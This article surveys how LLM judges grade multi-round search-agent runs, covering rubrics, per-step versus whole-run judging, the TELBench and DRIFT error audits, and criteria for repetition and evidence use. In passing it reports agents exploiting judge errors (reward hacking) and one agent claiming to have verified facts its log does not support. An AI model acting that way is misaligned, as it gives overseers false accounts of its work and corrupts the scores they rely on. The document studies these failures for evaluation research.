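# Using an LLM judge to score multi-round search: rubrics, point deductions and reliability

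## What a search trajectory is and why its process is graded

A search agent is a large language model that answers a question by calling a search tool over several rounds. It writes a query, reads the results, and then either searches again or answers. OpenAI's and Google's Deep Research products are examples. Developers mostly evaluate these agents by checking the final answer, but some also grade the search that led to it. Because the record of one run can be very long, they often have a second language model grade it against written criteria.

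### How a search agent works

Da Costa and Souza Filho built a small search agent for *LLM Agents for Search via Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Level Self-Evaluation*. The model receives a question and some formatting rules. It writes out its reasoning, then either a query or an answer, each inside its own pair of tags. When it closes a query tag, the software pauses the model, runs the query against a document collection, adds the best-matching passages to the text and lets the model continue. At every step, the model's input is the whole history so far. The instructions contain no search strategy, so the model has to work out how to break up the question, how often to search and when to stop.

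A round is one pass through this loop, in which the agent reasons, sends one or more queries, and receives the results. The agent above may send only one query per round, but others send several at once. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on the same 830 questions. GLM 5.1 averaged 1.87 queries per search turn, and gpt-oss-120b averaged one. gpt-oss-120b sent 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took three times as many turns, so how much more it searched depends on whether we count queries or turns.

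The trajectory is the full ordered record of a run: question, reasoning, queries, results and final answer. Liu and Zhu write it as

$$\xi = (\tau_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action (a tool call or an answer), and $o_t$ is whatever the tool returned. The last step has no $o$, because the run ends there, either with an answer or because the agent hit a limit on turns, time or text length. Their formula leaves out the question itself, but a judge can hardly do without it, so it counts as part of the trajectory here. Other names for the same record are "transcript" and "trace", the words that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and OpenAI's *Trace grading* respectively prefer.

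Trajectories vary widely in length. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned runs into graphs with a node for each query. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the median graph had 6 nodes for the agent with the least search training and 103 for the agent MiroThinker.

### Judges, rubrics and two kinds of score

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. Its rubric is the written set of criteria and scoring rules. Each criterion covers one quality, such as repetition. In many rubrics, a run starts with full marks and the judge deducts points for each fault it finds.

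An outcome score is based only on the final answer, while a process score is based on how the agent carried out the search. For agents in general, Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment. If a booking agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A search agent normally leaves nothing behind except its answer, so its outcome score is based on that answer.

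A language model can score both the outcome and the process, but the process is much harder to score. For the outcome, the judge decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. The process usually has no reference, so the judge has to rely on a rubric instead. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *SRR-Judge* that nobody has a list of the correct search actions on the open web, and that a small change in a query can bring back entirely different pages.

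### The Levi Casey example

The running example is a question from a case study in *AI-SearchPlanner* (Mei, Yang and Chen, 2025): in what county is the city that borders the capital of the state where Levi Casey was born? Casey was an early member of the US Congress. The reference answer is Richland County, South Carolina.

In the real run in that paper, the agent searched five times. It found that Casey was born in South Carolina and that the capital is Columbia, then searched for a city bordering Columbia and got back three passages about Columbia itself. It never found a bordering city, but reasoned that because Columbia is the seat of Richland County, the neighbouring city must be in Richland County too. That doesn't follow, since according to the same passages part of Columbia extends into Lexington County. The answer was still right, and the paper presents the run as a success.

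The trajectory below is invented. It uses the real question and real geography, but no agent produced it.

| Round | Query | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | where was Levi Casey born | He was born in South Carolina |
| 2 | capital of South Carolina | Columbia |
| 3 | which city is South Carolina's state capital | Columbia, again |
| 4, version A | cities that border it | A passage naming Forest Acres as a city that borders Columbia |
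| 4, version B | cities that border Columbia, South Carolina | The same passage |

The agent then answers "Richland County", which is correct because Forest Acres is in that county. But the passage in round 4 doesn't name a county, and the agent never searched for one. Round 3 also added nothing, since round 2 had already identified the capital.

Versions A and B differ only in the wording of the fourth query. A real search engine would probably do badly with "cities that border it", because the query doesn't include the name of the place, but the example assumes the same result for both wordings. Both versions therefore get the same outcome score. It is less obvious whether they should get the same process score, because the query in version A is plainly worse but did no harm this time.

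### Right answers from memory and luck

The log of the invented run doesn't show where the model got "Richland County". It may have remembered where Forest Acres is, or guessed from the county of the neighbouring capital, as the real agent did. Sang and colleagues note this limit of their own method, which can't detect anything that shapes the model's behaviour without appearing in the log.

Models answer enough questions correctly from memory to distort outcome scores. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test in which several leading models answered questions from search benchmarks with every tool switched off. Across 24 pairings of model and benchmark, the models got an average of 38.9% of questions right in at least one of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 did best on BrowseComp, at 44.5%. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports a similar test on 3,869 questions without retrieval, in which a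 DeepSeek model matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% and the smaller Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen to write the answers in their experiments because with DeepSeek they couldn't have told good searching from prior knowledge.

Liu and Zhu's results suggest otherwise. On questions where only some agents retrieved the decisive documents, those agents were right most of the time, while the others were almost never right. If models already know so many answers, why don't they give them when the search fails?

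A second experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* suggests a reason. It removed every document supporting the correct answer from the search index and let the agents search what remained. Average accuracy fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% for the same models without search. Fruitless searches seem to make models abandon answers they would otherwise have given. Under normal conditions, more than half of the agents' queries started from something the model had produced in its own reasoning. So a run that relies on memory will often look like a guess followed by a search that confirms it. The record of such a run contains good evidence, so a judge that checks only for evidence would miss the reliance on memory.

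It is possible to correct an outcome score for memory, up to a point. Mei and colleagues do it by also asking the answering model the question with no search, and again with a single plain search. Their outcome reward is

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + s - \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

where $s$ is 1 if the agent's answer is right and $b$ is 1 if either of the simpler methods also got it right. A correct answer earns 1.5 when the simpler methods failed and 1 when one of them succeeded. A wrong answer earns 0.5 or 0 on the same principle. This shows whether the question needed a multi-round search. It can't show whether a particular run used what it found. In the paper's case study both simpler methods got the Levi Casey question wrong (they gave Grundy County and Jefferson County), so the run with the invalid inference would collect the full 1.5.

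Faulty successes of this kind aren't rare. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found process errors in 36.9% of successful runs. Other successful runs are merely wasteful. Sang and colleagues describe one that reached the right answer through a string of near-duplicate queries.

### Wrong answers from sound searches

The real Levi Casey run also contains a small example of the opposite case. Its fourth query, "city that shares a border with Columbia, South Carolina", was clear and well aimed, but the search tool returned three passages about Columbia and no neighbouring city. If the agent had stopped there and admitted that it couldn't find one, its outcome score would have been zero, though the document collection or the retriever would have been largely at fault. Da Costa and Souza Filho saw the same problem in their own system, where the retriever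 often returned the same passages however the agent rephrased its query. Zhang and colleagues cite the search environment's results as one reason no judge's process ratings can perfectly match answer correctness.

The index isn't responsible for every failed search, though. Liu and Zhu split failures into retrieval gaps, where the agent never retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer, and utilization gaps, where it retrieved one and still failed. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of errors for five of their six agents. But the sufficient documents were in the collection, so better queries might have found many of them. A retrieval gap can come from a poor query, a poor retriever or both, and telling which requires reading the queries.

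An agent can also search in an orderly way and still fail through its own fault. Sang and colleagues compute a process score from their graphs, based on how evidence flows from queries to the answer. They audited 100 runs, chosen from 1,350 because the score and the answer disagreed. In 68 the search scored well but the answer was wrong, and in the other 32 the reverse was true. Because of how the runs were chosen, this split is little evidence of how often each kind occurs. In one of the 68, the agent decided early on, without evidence, that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars. It then built an orderly chain of queries on that assumption, even as it retrieved facts that contradicted it. Process scores can miss such errors. This one rewarded the orderly queries and didn't check whether the chosen candidate fitted the facts.

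Anthropic warns against checking that an agent followed a fixed sequence of steps, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers didn't foresee. It concludes that it is often better to grade what an agent produces than the path it took. This is a strong objection to a rubric that demands, say, a separate search for every link in the Levi Casey chain, because an agent that found one page covering Columbia's neighbours and their counties would lose points for being efficient. The objection is weaker for a criterion such as "does not repeat a search that has already succeeded", which leaves the route open. Anthropic also recommends checking that the sources a research agent retrieved support its claims, which is hard to do from the answer alone.

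### What people use process scores for

Agents with similar accuracy can fail for different reasons. In Liu and Zhu's accuracy table, Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 68.6%, but most of Kimi's failures were utilization gaps and most of DeepSeek's were retrieval gaps. *TRACE* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "high-score illusion" for the problem with ranking agents on answers alone. It instead multiplies correctness by measures of efficiency and reasoning quality. This distinguishes correct answers by how well the agent reached them, but every wrong answer still gets zero, however sound the search. *MiroEval* (2026), which covers agents that write long research reports, scores the process separately from the report.

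When the purpose of grading is to diagnose faults, naming the fault is more useful than the score. *SearchAuditor* (2026) includes 1,243 annotated failed runs, sorted by what happened to the decisive evidence. For example, the agent never looked for it, found it but didn't verify it, or attached it to the wrong person or thing. OpenAI also recommends grading traces for the more routine purpose of catching changes that have made an agent worse.

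**Filtering training data.** Developers often train a search agent to imitate good runs, which they must first select. When Zhang and colleagues generate such runs, a judge scores five candidate versions of each step out of 5, and the run continues from the best one. If none scores above 4, the judge rewrites the best one. The researchers then discard runs that end in a wrong answer or a formatting error and train on the rest. Checking only the final answer would keep both versions of the Levi Casey run, including the one with the repeated search.

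**Rewarding an agent in training.** In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many questions, and the training procedure makes the behaviour in high-scoring runs more likely. Mei and colleagues add a process reward of up to 0.5 to the outcome reward above. A language model assigns this process reward using a deduction rubric. Da Costa and Souza Filho have the agent grade its own trajectories. The instructions for writing criteria in *ARBOR* (2026) exclude any that only re-check the answer, since the outcome score already covers that.

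Scoring errors probably matter most in this last use. If a judge occasionally deducts a point wrongly, it adds some noise to a comparison between agents, but an agent in training can learn to exploit the judge's errors, which is called reward hacking. Da Costa and Souza Filho used a few simple criteria to guard against it. But rewarding only the answer also causes problems, because training on the Levi Casey run would reinforce everything in it, including the pointless third round and the missing county search.

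## What the judge reads: the whole run, one round or one segment

The invented Levi Casey run repeats a search in round 3 and never searches for the county, and a process score should catch both faults. A judge that reads round 3 alone will miss the repetition, because the query is clear and brings back the right city. If the judge reads only as far as round 4, it can't be sure the county search is missing, because the agent might do it next. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the trajectory to show the judge and how many calls to split the reading across.

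### Ways to divide a run

The simplest design sends the judge the whole trajectory and all the criteria in one call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose this design in *OSWorld-Pro* after trying two others. They study agents that click and type on a desktop rather than search agents, but their judge has a similar job. For every step, it decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

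They began with a separate call for every pairing of a step with a subgoal. A typical run has about 55 steps and 9 subgoals, so this takes roughly 500 calls just to identify which subgoal each step served. They then tried one call per step, including a list of the subgoals the judge had assigned to earlier steps. This needed far fewer calls, but each had to wait for the previous one to finish. Since the judge was mostly reusing information from earlier calls, they finally put everything into a single request. It could contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it.

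The paper measures the judge with F1, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The best judge came close to human performance at identifying which subgoal a step targeted (97.0 against 98.4) and at judging completion (94.3 against 97.6). It did much worse at judging whether a step made progress (74.7 against 94.1), which is the label closest to what a search rubric measures in a round. The paper reports no scores for the two dropped designs, so the single call clearly works but is not necessarily more accurate.

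Another option is to call the judge once per criterion and give it the whole run each time. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) grades desktop assistants this way. Its tasks average 6.5 criteria, so the judge reads each run six or seven times on average, but it answers only one question at a time, and its verdict on one criterion can't affect the next. The judge also gets every screenshot from the run, whereas the agent keeps only the 20 most recent. If a search agent trims its context in a similar way, the judge might penalise it for repeating a search it could no longer see.

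A judge can also work through the run round by round. SRR-Judge rates each step, and CW-GRPO, a method for training search agents, labels each round. Or the judge can read the run in segments, each made up of several actions that share one aim, as in the TELBench benchmark (described below).

### Judging a step without knowing what comes next

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls the judge once per step and withholds everything that happened afterwards. The judge sees the conversation so far, the agent's list of tools and the current step, but not its own earlier verdicts. The researchers chose this setup because a judge that intervenes during a run, or rewards each step as it happens, can't see later steps either. The agents in the study handle customer support and data-science coding.

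Their prompt partly makes up for the judge not seeing later steps. If the agent says it will do something, the judge should assume that it does so in the next step, unless the run ends there. Under this rule, a judge of the Levi Casey run would have no reason to complain about the county in round 4, but could object to the omission once the agent answered.

Three annotators, who could see the full runs, checked 1,131 flags that the judges had raised. They accepted both the location and the explanation for 555, accepted only the location for 289, and rejected the other 287. They rejected 41% of the flags from GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and 16% at high effort. No judge in the study saw the later steps, so we can't tell how many of the rejected flags came from withholding them. The annotators checked only what a judge had flagged, so we also don't know how many faults the judges missed.

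### Whole-run and per-step judges compared

In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) compared two judges with human labels on the same 128 runs of a phone agent. The whole-run judge received every screenshot and action and the final answer, and graded all the criteria in one call. The per-step judge received one screenshot with the agent's action and reasoning, and listed the criteria now satisfied. A criterion counted as met if any step met it.

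| | Whole-run judge | Per-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with humans on pass or fail | 89% (κ = 0.77) | 80% (κ = 0.61) |
| Agreement with humans on single criteria | 86% (κ = 0.69) | 81% (κ = 0.51) |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met | 79 | 188 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The whole-run judge did better on every measure. The per-step judge was too lenient, giving an average rubric score of 0.83 compared with the humans' 0.70.

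This test doesn't isolate the effect of the unit of judgment, though, because the per-step judge also had no history and the any-step rule turns a single lenient verdict into a permanent pass. The rule would be even worse for search. Every run would pass "Does not repeat a successful search", since that is always true of the first round. A per-round judge of repetition needs the earlier queries and the opposite rule, where one violation fails the run.

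The figure of 0.77 also depends on the judge and the agent. When Jang and colleagues regraded the same runs with other models, κ ranged from 0.51 for the full-size GPT-5.4, which failed many runs that humans had passed, to 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash. On two sets of 32 runs from other agents, the original judge's κ was 0.49 and 0.60. It made no errors on 29 criteria about taps and swipes but erred on about 15% of those concerning what the agent reported or answered. Most search criteria are more like the second kind. Each of the 128 runs had only one human grader, so we don't know how well two humans would have agreed.

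### Scoring only what a round adds

A per-round judge can spot repetition without rereading the whole history if it has a running list of what the agent has already established, as in *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The agents in that paper write research reports using a Search tool, which returns links and snippets, and a Visit tool, which extracts the content of chosen pages. Each task has a rubric for the final report, and the judge also uses it to score page visits.

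For each rubric item $k$, the judge keeps a list $H_{t,k}$ of supporting points accepted before turn $t$. When the agent visits a page, the judge compares the new evidence with this list and assigns a contribution $g_{t,k}$: 0 for nothing new, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for high-value new evidence. The credit for the visit, and the updated list, are

$$c_t = \min\Big(1, \sum_k g_{t,k}\Big), \qquad H_{t+1,k} = H_{t,k} \cup \Delta H_{t,k}$$

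where $\Delta H_{t,k}$ holds the newly accepted points. Suppose the Levi Casey agent had opened a page in every round, and one rubric item asked for the state capital. The page in round 2 could earn 0.5 for that item. The page in round 3 would earn nothing, although it's just as relevant and just as correct.

To measure the list's effect, they rescored fixed runs with and without it. For the agent trained on process credit, 12.0% of the page and item pairings that received the top score without the list fell to zero with it. For an agent trained only on its final reports, 20.9% did. Removing the list during training lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 3.0 points, and removing process credit altogether lowered it by 3.5, so process credit that didn't account for earlier evidence added only about half a point.

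A search shares the credit for any later visit to a page it returned, so its score depends on later rounds. For results the agent never opens, a separate judge awards 0.1 for each rubric item that a snippet supports. That judge doesn't use the list, so a repeated search could apparently earn the same 0.1 again.

### Retrieved text and reference answers

In Dr.Credit, a language model reduces each page to at most 2,048 tokens of evidence and summary, guided by the agent's stated goal. The judge scores the extracted evidence, which keeps its calls short but means its scores can't reflect anything the extraction left out. In the real Levi Casey run, for example, a summary reading "Columbia is the capital and the seat of Richland County" would be accurate but would omit the mention of Lexington County that undermines the agent's inference.

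A reference answer helps the judge in some runs and may mislead it in others. If an agent settles on the wrong person early, a judge with the reference can see the mistake at once, while a judge without it has to check the clues. But in the Levi Casey run, the judge would see from the reference that "Richland County" is right and might then look less closely at how the agent got there. None of these studies compares the same judge with and without the reference answer. Dr.Credit uses no reference answer and relies on the rubric, which still describes what a good report should contain.

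### TELBench: finding the harmful segment

The most detailed evidence on segments comes from deep-research agents. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang and colleagues (not the OSWorld-Pro team) ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 tasks from three benchmarks. They ran each model in two agent frameworks, MiroFlow and OAgent, producing 2,790 trajectories.

They cut each trajectory into "semantic spans", which are unbroken stretches of work towards one local objective. A new span begins when the agent changes its search target, its set of candidates, the time period, the condition it is checking or the aim of its reasoning. Rewritten queries, retries and neighbouring searches with the same goal stay together. Rounds 2 and 3 of the Levi Casey run would probably form one span, since both look for the capital. Spans make a long log much easier to handle, but one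 verdict per span doesn't show which query inside it was the repeat.

A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises a judgment that is mistaken, unsupported, contradicted or premature, and that judgment affects the path to the answer. Ordinary exploration, failed searches, tentative guesses, mistakes the agent recovers from and tool noise don't count. For example, an agent can search for the wrong person without committing an error, as long as it doesn't treat that person as the answer before checking.

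Two language models from different families first proposed error spans for each run. Two human experts, drawn from a pool of seven, then read the full run, accepted or rejected the proposals, added errors the models had missed and settled disagreements. Each of the seven spent more than 300 hours on the work. Starting from the models' proposals probably helped the experts find more errors, but it may have drawn their attention away from errors that neither model had proposed. The annotation screen also showed the experts the reference answer.

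They found at least one error in 1,890 of the 2,790 runs, including 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. That means about a quarter of the runs with an error still ended in the right answer. Even in failed runs, only 17.4% of spans were errors, so a judge that marked every span in a failed run as an error would be wrong about most of them.

Errors were rare in retrieval spans (2.9%) but common in spans where the agent chose between candidates (60.5%) or wrote its final answer (51.8%). This suggests that a rubric that scores only queries would miss most of the harm. Part of the difference comes from the definition of an error, which excludes failed searches. Retrieval would look considerably worse under a rubric that penalises waste.

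For the TELBench test, Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 of the trajectories with errors. Each had to have clear span boundaries, an error that can be verified from the trajectory alone, and enough harmless spans to make the error hard to find. They classed 600 as easy and 400 as hard. The hard ones are longer or have subtler and more thinly spread errors. The average trajectory has 11.95 spans. A judge receives the question and the text of the spans in order, but not the reference answer, and has to return the spans that contain errors.

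### How DRIFT audits a run

A plain judge reads all the spans once and identifies the errors. Wang and colleagues also built DRIFT, which follows the agent's claims through the run instead of asking about each span separately.

To build a **claim ledger**, one LLM call reads the whole trajectory and lists the claims that decide the answer, preferably three to five. For each claim, it records where the agent introduced it, where later work began to depend on it, which spans reuse it, and how firmly the agent holds it. A name is exploratory if it appears only in a query and becomes consequential once the agent builds on it.

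In the **support check**, another call looks for the evidence behind each claim and marks the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. This call is prompted for broad coverage, so it will raise some false alarms. Specialist auditors, each focused on one kind of problem such as confused identities or faulty calculations, then examine the doubtful claims. They confirm a suspected error, dismiss it or move it to the span where the agent committed to it.

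The last call, **dependency tracing**, follows each unsupported claim through the run and marks the spans that commit to it, reuse it or put it in the final answer. A weakly supported claim doesn't count as an error if the agent never relied on it.

In the invented Levi Casey run, the ledger would contain the claim that Forest Acres is in Richland County. The support check should find no passage that supports this claim, and the tracing should mark the final answer as an error even though it's correct. DRIFT would not flag the repeated search in round 3, which adds no false claim, or the vague query in version A. It checks whether the agent had grounds for its answer, so a rubric that also covers query quality would need another judge for that part.

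### Scores on easy and hard runs

The table gives F1 for finding all the error spans, then first-error accuracy, the percentage of runs in which the judge identified the earliest error span. Each cell lists the plain judge's score first and DRIFT's second.

| Judge model | Easy: F1 | Easy: first error | Hard: F1 | Hard: first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 → 57.8 | 16.0 → 34.5 | 17.3 → 39.6 | 1.8 → 7.5 |
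| GPT-5.4 | 36.1 → 58.5 | 21.5 → 29.8 | 30.7 → 43.5 | 5.0 → 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.0 → 60.0 | 15.7 → 32.2 | 18.7 → 47.3 | 4.8 → 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.4 → 52.9 | 20.5 → 27.2 | 27.4 → 41.6 | 8.5 → 9.0 |

DRIFT greatly improves F1 for every model, but it improves accuracy on the first error much less. The largest gain there over the whole test is 13.4 percentage points, and the best overall accuracy is 24.1%. These models are older than the GPT-5.6 judges in OSWorld-Pro, and newer models may well do better.

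More work alone doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers gave the same task to two general-purpose coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, the results were inconsistent. With DeepSeek as the model, Codex used more than twice as many tokens as the plain judge, but overall F1 fell from 22.5 to 12.1. When the researchers added DRIFT's stages one at a time, the claim ledger brought the largest gain.

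The plain judges' weakness may be partly due to their prompt, though. It told them to "prefer a sparse set" of harmful spans, which discourages them from reporting doubtful cases. DRIFT's support check had the opposite instruction. A plain judge told to report doubtful cases would probably have found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

Both methods got worse as the number of spans grew, but DRIFT did better at every length. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players' scores and careers. It settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final without checking the clues together. Several spans later, it used the winner's professional debut to satisfy a clue about the loser. Most plain judges flagged this contradiction but not the early commitment that led to it. DRIFT found all four errors in the chain when it ran on Claude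 or DeepSeek.

In another example, the agent gave the right title for an essay but claimed to have verified facts for which its log contained no evidence. Many plain judges reported no errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the correct answer influenced them. Since the judges had no reference answer, though, the confident tone of the agent's report may have persuaded them instead.

### The price in calls, context and missed faults

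The amount of text a judge has to read depends heavily on the unit. Suppose a run has $T$ rounds of equal length and the rubric has $C$ criteria. One call for the whole run reads $T$ rounds of text, and one call per criterion reads $CT$. One call per round, with the history so far, reads

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

rounds. The table works this out for 20 rounds and 5 criteria.

| What each call covers | Calls | Rounds of text read | Faults it is likely to miss |
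|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, all criteria | 1 | 20 | Early commitments in a long log |
| Whole run, one criterion | 5 | 100 | Probably the same, with less risk of skipping a criterion |
| One round with its history | 20 | 210 | Early steps whose harm shows only later |
| One round alone | 20 | 20 | Repetition, and anything else that depends on earlier rounds |
| Whole run, one verdict per segment | 1 | 20 | Repeated or vague queries inside a segment |

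Caching the shared history reduces the compute needed for the 210 rounds, but the judge must still process a long context in its later calls. Dr.Credit's running list avoids most of the rereading, though it needs about 29 judge calls per run during training. Total training time still fell by 14.9% compared with rewarding only the final report, partly because the agents learned to finish in fewer turns.

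DRIFT used between 1.6 and 4.7 times as many tokens as a plain judge, depending on the model. The inputs were fairly short. With DeepSeek, the plain judge read about 5,600 tokens per trajectory, or fewer than 500 per span, which is too few to include full web pages. Auditing complete retrieved text would cost more and would probably be harder. The choice of model can affect cost even more than the judge's design. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang and colleagues paid about $250 to judge all 305 tasks with their best model and about $15 with the smallest. The smallest model's average F1 across the four step labels was 75.7, compared with 82.0 for the best.

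For a deduction rubric, missed faults are the most serious of these problems, because the judge deducts nothing for a fault it overlooks. On TELBench, the plain GPT-5.4 judge found on average 34% of a run's error spans in the easy set and 23% in the hard set. DRIFT raised this to 63% and 36%. A long run with subtle faults could therefore keep most of its points because the judge missed them.

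## The criteria: clear queries, repetition, use of evidence and stopping

A judge can deduct points only for the faults its rubric describes, and a loose description will lead it to deduct them in the wrong places. Search rubrics commonly cover four qualities: clear queries, no pointless repetition, good use of evidence, and stopping at the right time. Their wording differs enough that the same search can pass one rubric and fail another.

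### Query clarity

A clear query makes sense to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the run. It names the person, place or thing it is about and asks for one piece of information. It is specific enough that the useful page doesn't get lost among others, but not so narrow that no page could match it. In the invented Levi Casey run, "cities that border Columbia, South Carolina" is a clear query, but "cities that border it" isn't, because it doesn't name the city.

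*F2DR* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest wording. It grades agents that plan each round as a set of search tasks, each with its own list of keywords. Under its "atomicity" criterion, each keyword must be one unit of meaning, and a run fails if a keyword mixes several entities or subject areas. The only exception is that an agent may search for the user's question word for word. This exception produces odd results for multi-step questions. An agent could pass after searching for the full Levi Casey question, which involves a person, a state, a capital, a neighbouring city and a county, but would fail for searching "Levi Casey birthplace and state capital".

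*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser test. Its judge labels every search good or bad, and an unclear query is bad if it results in incorrect information. The judgment of clarity therefore depends on what the search engine returns. In the invented run, "Cities that border it" brought back the right passage, so this test would not mark it as bad. That may be acceptable in a training reward, but it's a poor way to diagnose an agent that writes vague queries and sometimes gets the right results by luck.

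A third version, in *Reading Is Not Reasoning* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gives full marks to a query that "targets the precise missing fact". This criterion is more about what the query is meant to find than how it is worded, and the judge has to know what information the agent still needs.

These rules give different verdicts on an example in *CriticSearch*, which asks whether Lloyd Corrigan or Percy Adlon began working in films first. Two agents both opened with the query "Lloyd Corrigan and Percy Adlon film debut". That query would fail the atomicity rule because it covers two people, but Zhang and colleagues mark it as well targeted. It did show that Corrigan started in the 1920s, though both agents needed another search for Adlon. The better rule probably depends on the agent. The agents in *F2DR* can search for several keywords in one round, so splitting a query adds little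 work. An agent limited to one query per round needs an extra round for each split, so trying both names at once is a reasonable risk.

The judge should read each query by itself when scoring its wording. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, ask their judge whether each query follows from the reasoning just before it. The query "Cities that border it" would pass that test if the reasoning mentioned Columbia, but the search engine receives only the query. A judge that reads the whole run can also fill in the missing name and overlook the fault. It needs the history only to decide whether the query was too broad or too narrow for the information still missing.

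### Repetition

"Repeating a search" can mean using the same words, asking for the same information, or getting the same evidence back. The most useful working definition combines the last two, so a search is a repeat if the agent has already asked for the same information and the search returns no new evidence that matters.

*BiCAA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 label each search "useful", "repeated" or "others", using criteria close to these. A search is "useful" if its results add relevant information, even if the agent has sent the same query before. A search that adds no relevant information is "repeated" if it duplicates an earlier request, even in different words, and "others" if it doesn't. "Others" includes sensible queries that found nothing.

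The *CriticSearch* prompt is harsher. A search is bad if it provides redundant information or repeats an earlier one, with no exception for a repeat that finds something. The prompt also says a search is good if it contributes to the answer, but doesn't specify which rule takes priority when both apply.

The "iteration innovation" criterion from Xiong and colleagues requires every round to add something and any second search on a topic to use new keywords or a new angle. The table shows the results of applying these rules literally, alongside those of a simple check for word overlap.

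| What happens | Word overlap | BiCAA | CriticSearch | F2DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, same passages | Flagged | Repeated | Bad | Fail |
| New words, same request, same passages | Usually missed | Repeated | Bad | Unclear |
| New words, same request, new evidence | Usually missed | Useful | Unclear | Pass |
| Same words, new evidence | Flagged | Useful | Unclear | Fail |

A run printed in *CriticSearch* shows why the third row matters. The question asks for the date of the mid-air collision that the film *Aftermath* is based on. The agent searched for "Aftermath midair plane collision date" and got general articles about collisions. It then replaced "plane" with "movie" and learned that the film was based on the Überlingen collision of July 2002. The second query had the same goal as the first but was better worded. A judge following the BiCAA rules would label the first search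 "others" and the second useful.

Code can check the wording without a judge. Fan and colleagues put each query in lower case, split it into a set of words and compare the sets with the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two queries together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

They count a query as a repeat if its index with any earlier query is at least 0.8. For one of their agents, exact matching found repeats in 5.70% of searches, while the 0.8 threshold found them in 10.16%.

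The index takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses rewordings. Rounds 2 and 3 of the Levi Casey run, "capital of South Carolina" and "which city is South Carolina's state capital", share three words out of nine, an index of 0.33. It also gives high scores to some queries that ask for different facts. "What was the population of Columbia South Carolina in 2010" and the same query for 2020 score 0.82. So code is best for finding exact or near-exact repeats, and the judge is left to compare what the queries ask for.

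Another way to detect repetition is to compare the documents each search returns. StepSearch, a training method that Huang and colleagues discuss, includes a penalty for documents the agent has already retrieved. This catches the Levi Casey repeat if both rounds return the same passages. But the penalty can be unfair when rewording doesn't change the results, as da Costa and Souza Filho often found, because the agent can't know in advance that a new wording will fail. A fairer rubric would allow one or two genuine rewordings and start deducting points when the agent continues after the results have stopped changing.

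To apply any of this, the judge needs all the earlier queries and the text they returned. With the queries alone, it can't tell the *Aftermath* repair from a wasted round.

### Use of evidence

An agent has to find a fact, read it correctly, act on it in the next round and base its answer on it. It can fail at any of these steps, so a single mark for "use of evidence" gives little idea of where a run went wrong.

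The "useful" label in *BiCAA* and the "good" label in *CriticSearch* mostly cover finding the fact, since both depend on whether a search returned something relevant. An agent can earn either label and then overlook the relevant passage. In the Corrigan and Adlon example, one of the agents didn't notice that its first search had already dated Corrigan's start in films, so it searched for that again.

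Xu and colleagues define faithful reading as reasoning that is a valid synthesis, summary or deduction from the passages just retrieved. Under their prompt, however, the judge only checks whether the model "considers the retrieved information". This is a much weaker test, because an agent can consider a passage and still misread it.

One run in *CriticSearch* shows the difference between considering evidence and agreeing with it. Asked for a rock band formed in Oxford that reached number 5 in the UK charts, the agent looked up Supergrass. The passages printed in the paper put the single "Alright" at number two and an album at number four. The agent wrote that Supergrass had reached number 5 with "Alright", then answered "Supergrass", which matches the reference. The paper presents this as a sign of improved reasoning. A judge asked only whether the agent considered the passages could reasonably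 say yes, but it should object if asked whether the agent contradicted them.

Even on the weaker wording, agents often fail. Xu and colleagues tested Search-R1, an open agent trained with rewards only for correct answers, on the two-step questions of HotpotQA. Its reasoning took account of the retrieved text 56.4% of the time. A variant of the agent did so only 23.6% of the time, although the two got almost the same share of answers exactly right (43.3% and 43.6%).

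An agent should base later queries on the evidence it finds. For example, a fact about Columbia should lead to a query about Columbia. Fan and colleagues use code to count the follow-up searches that reuse a name from the results. They compare an agent that reads its history as text with one that reads it as an image, which takes fewer tokens. The text-history agent reused a retrieved name in 43.05% of follow-up searches, and the visual-history agent did so in 28.53%.

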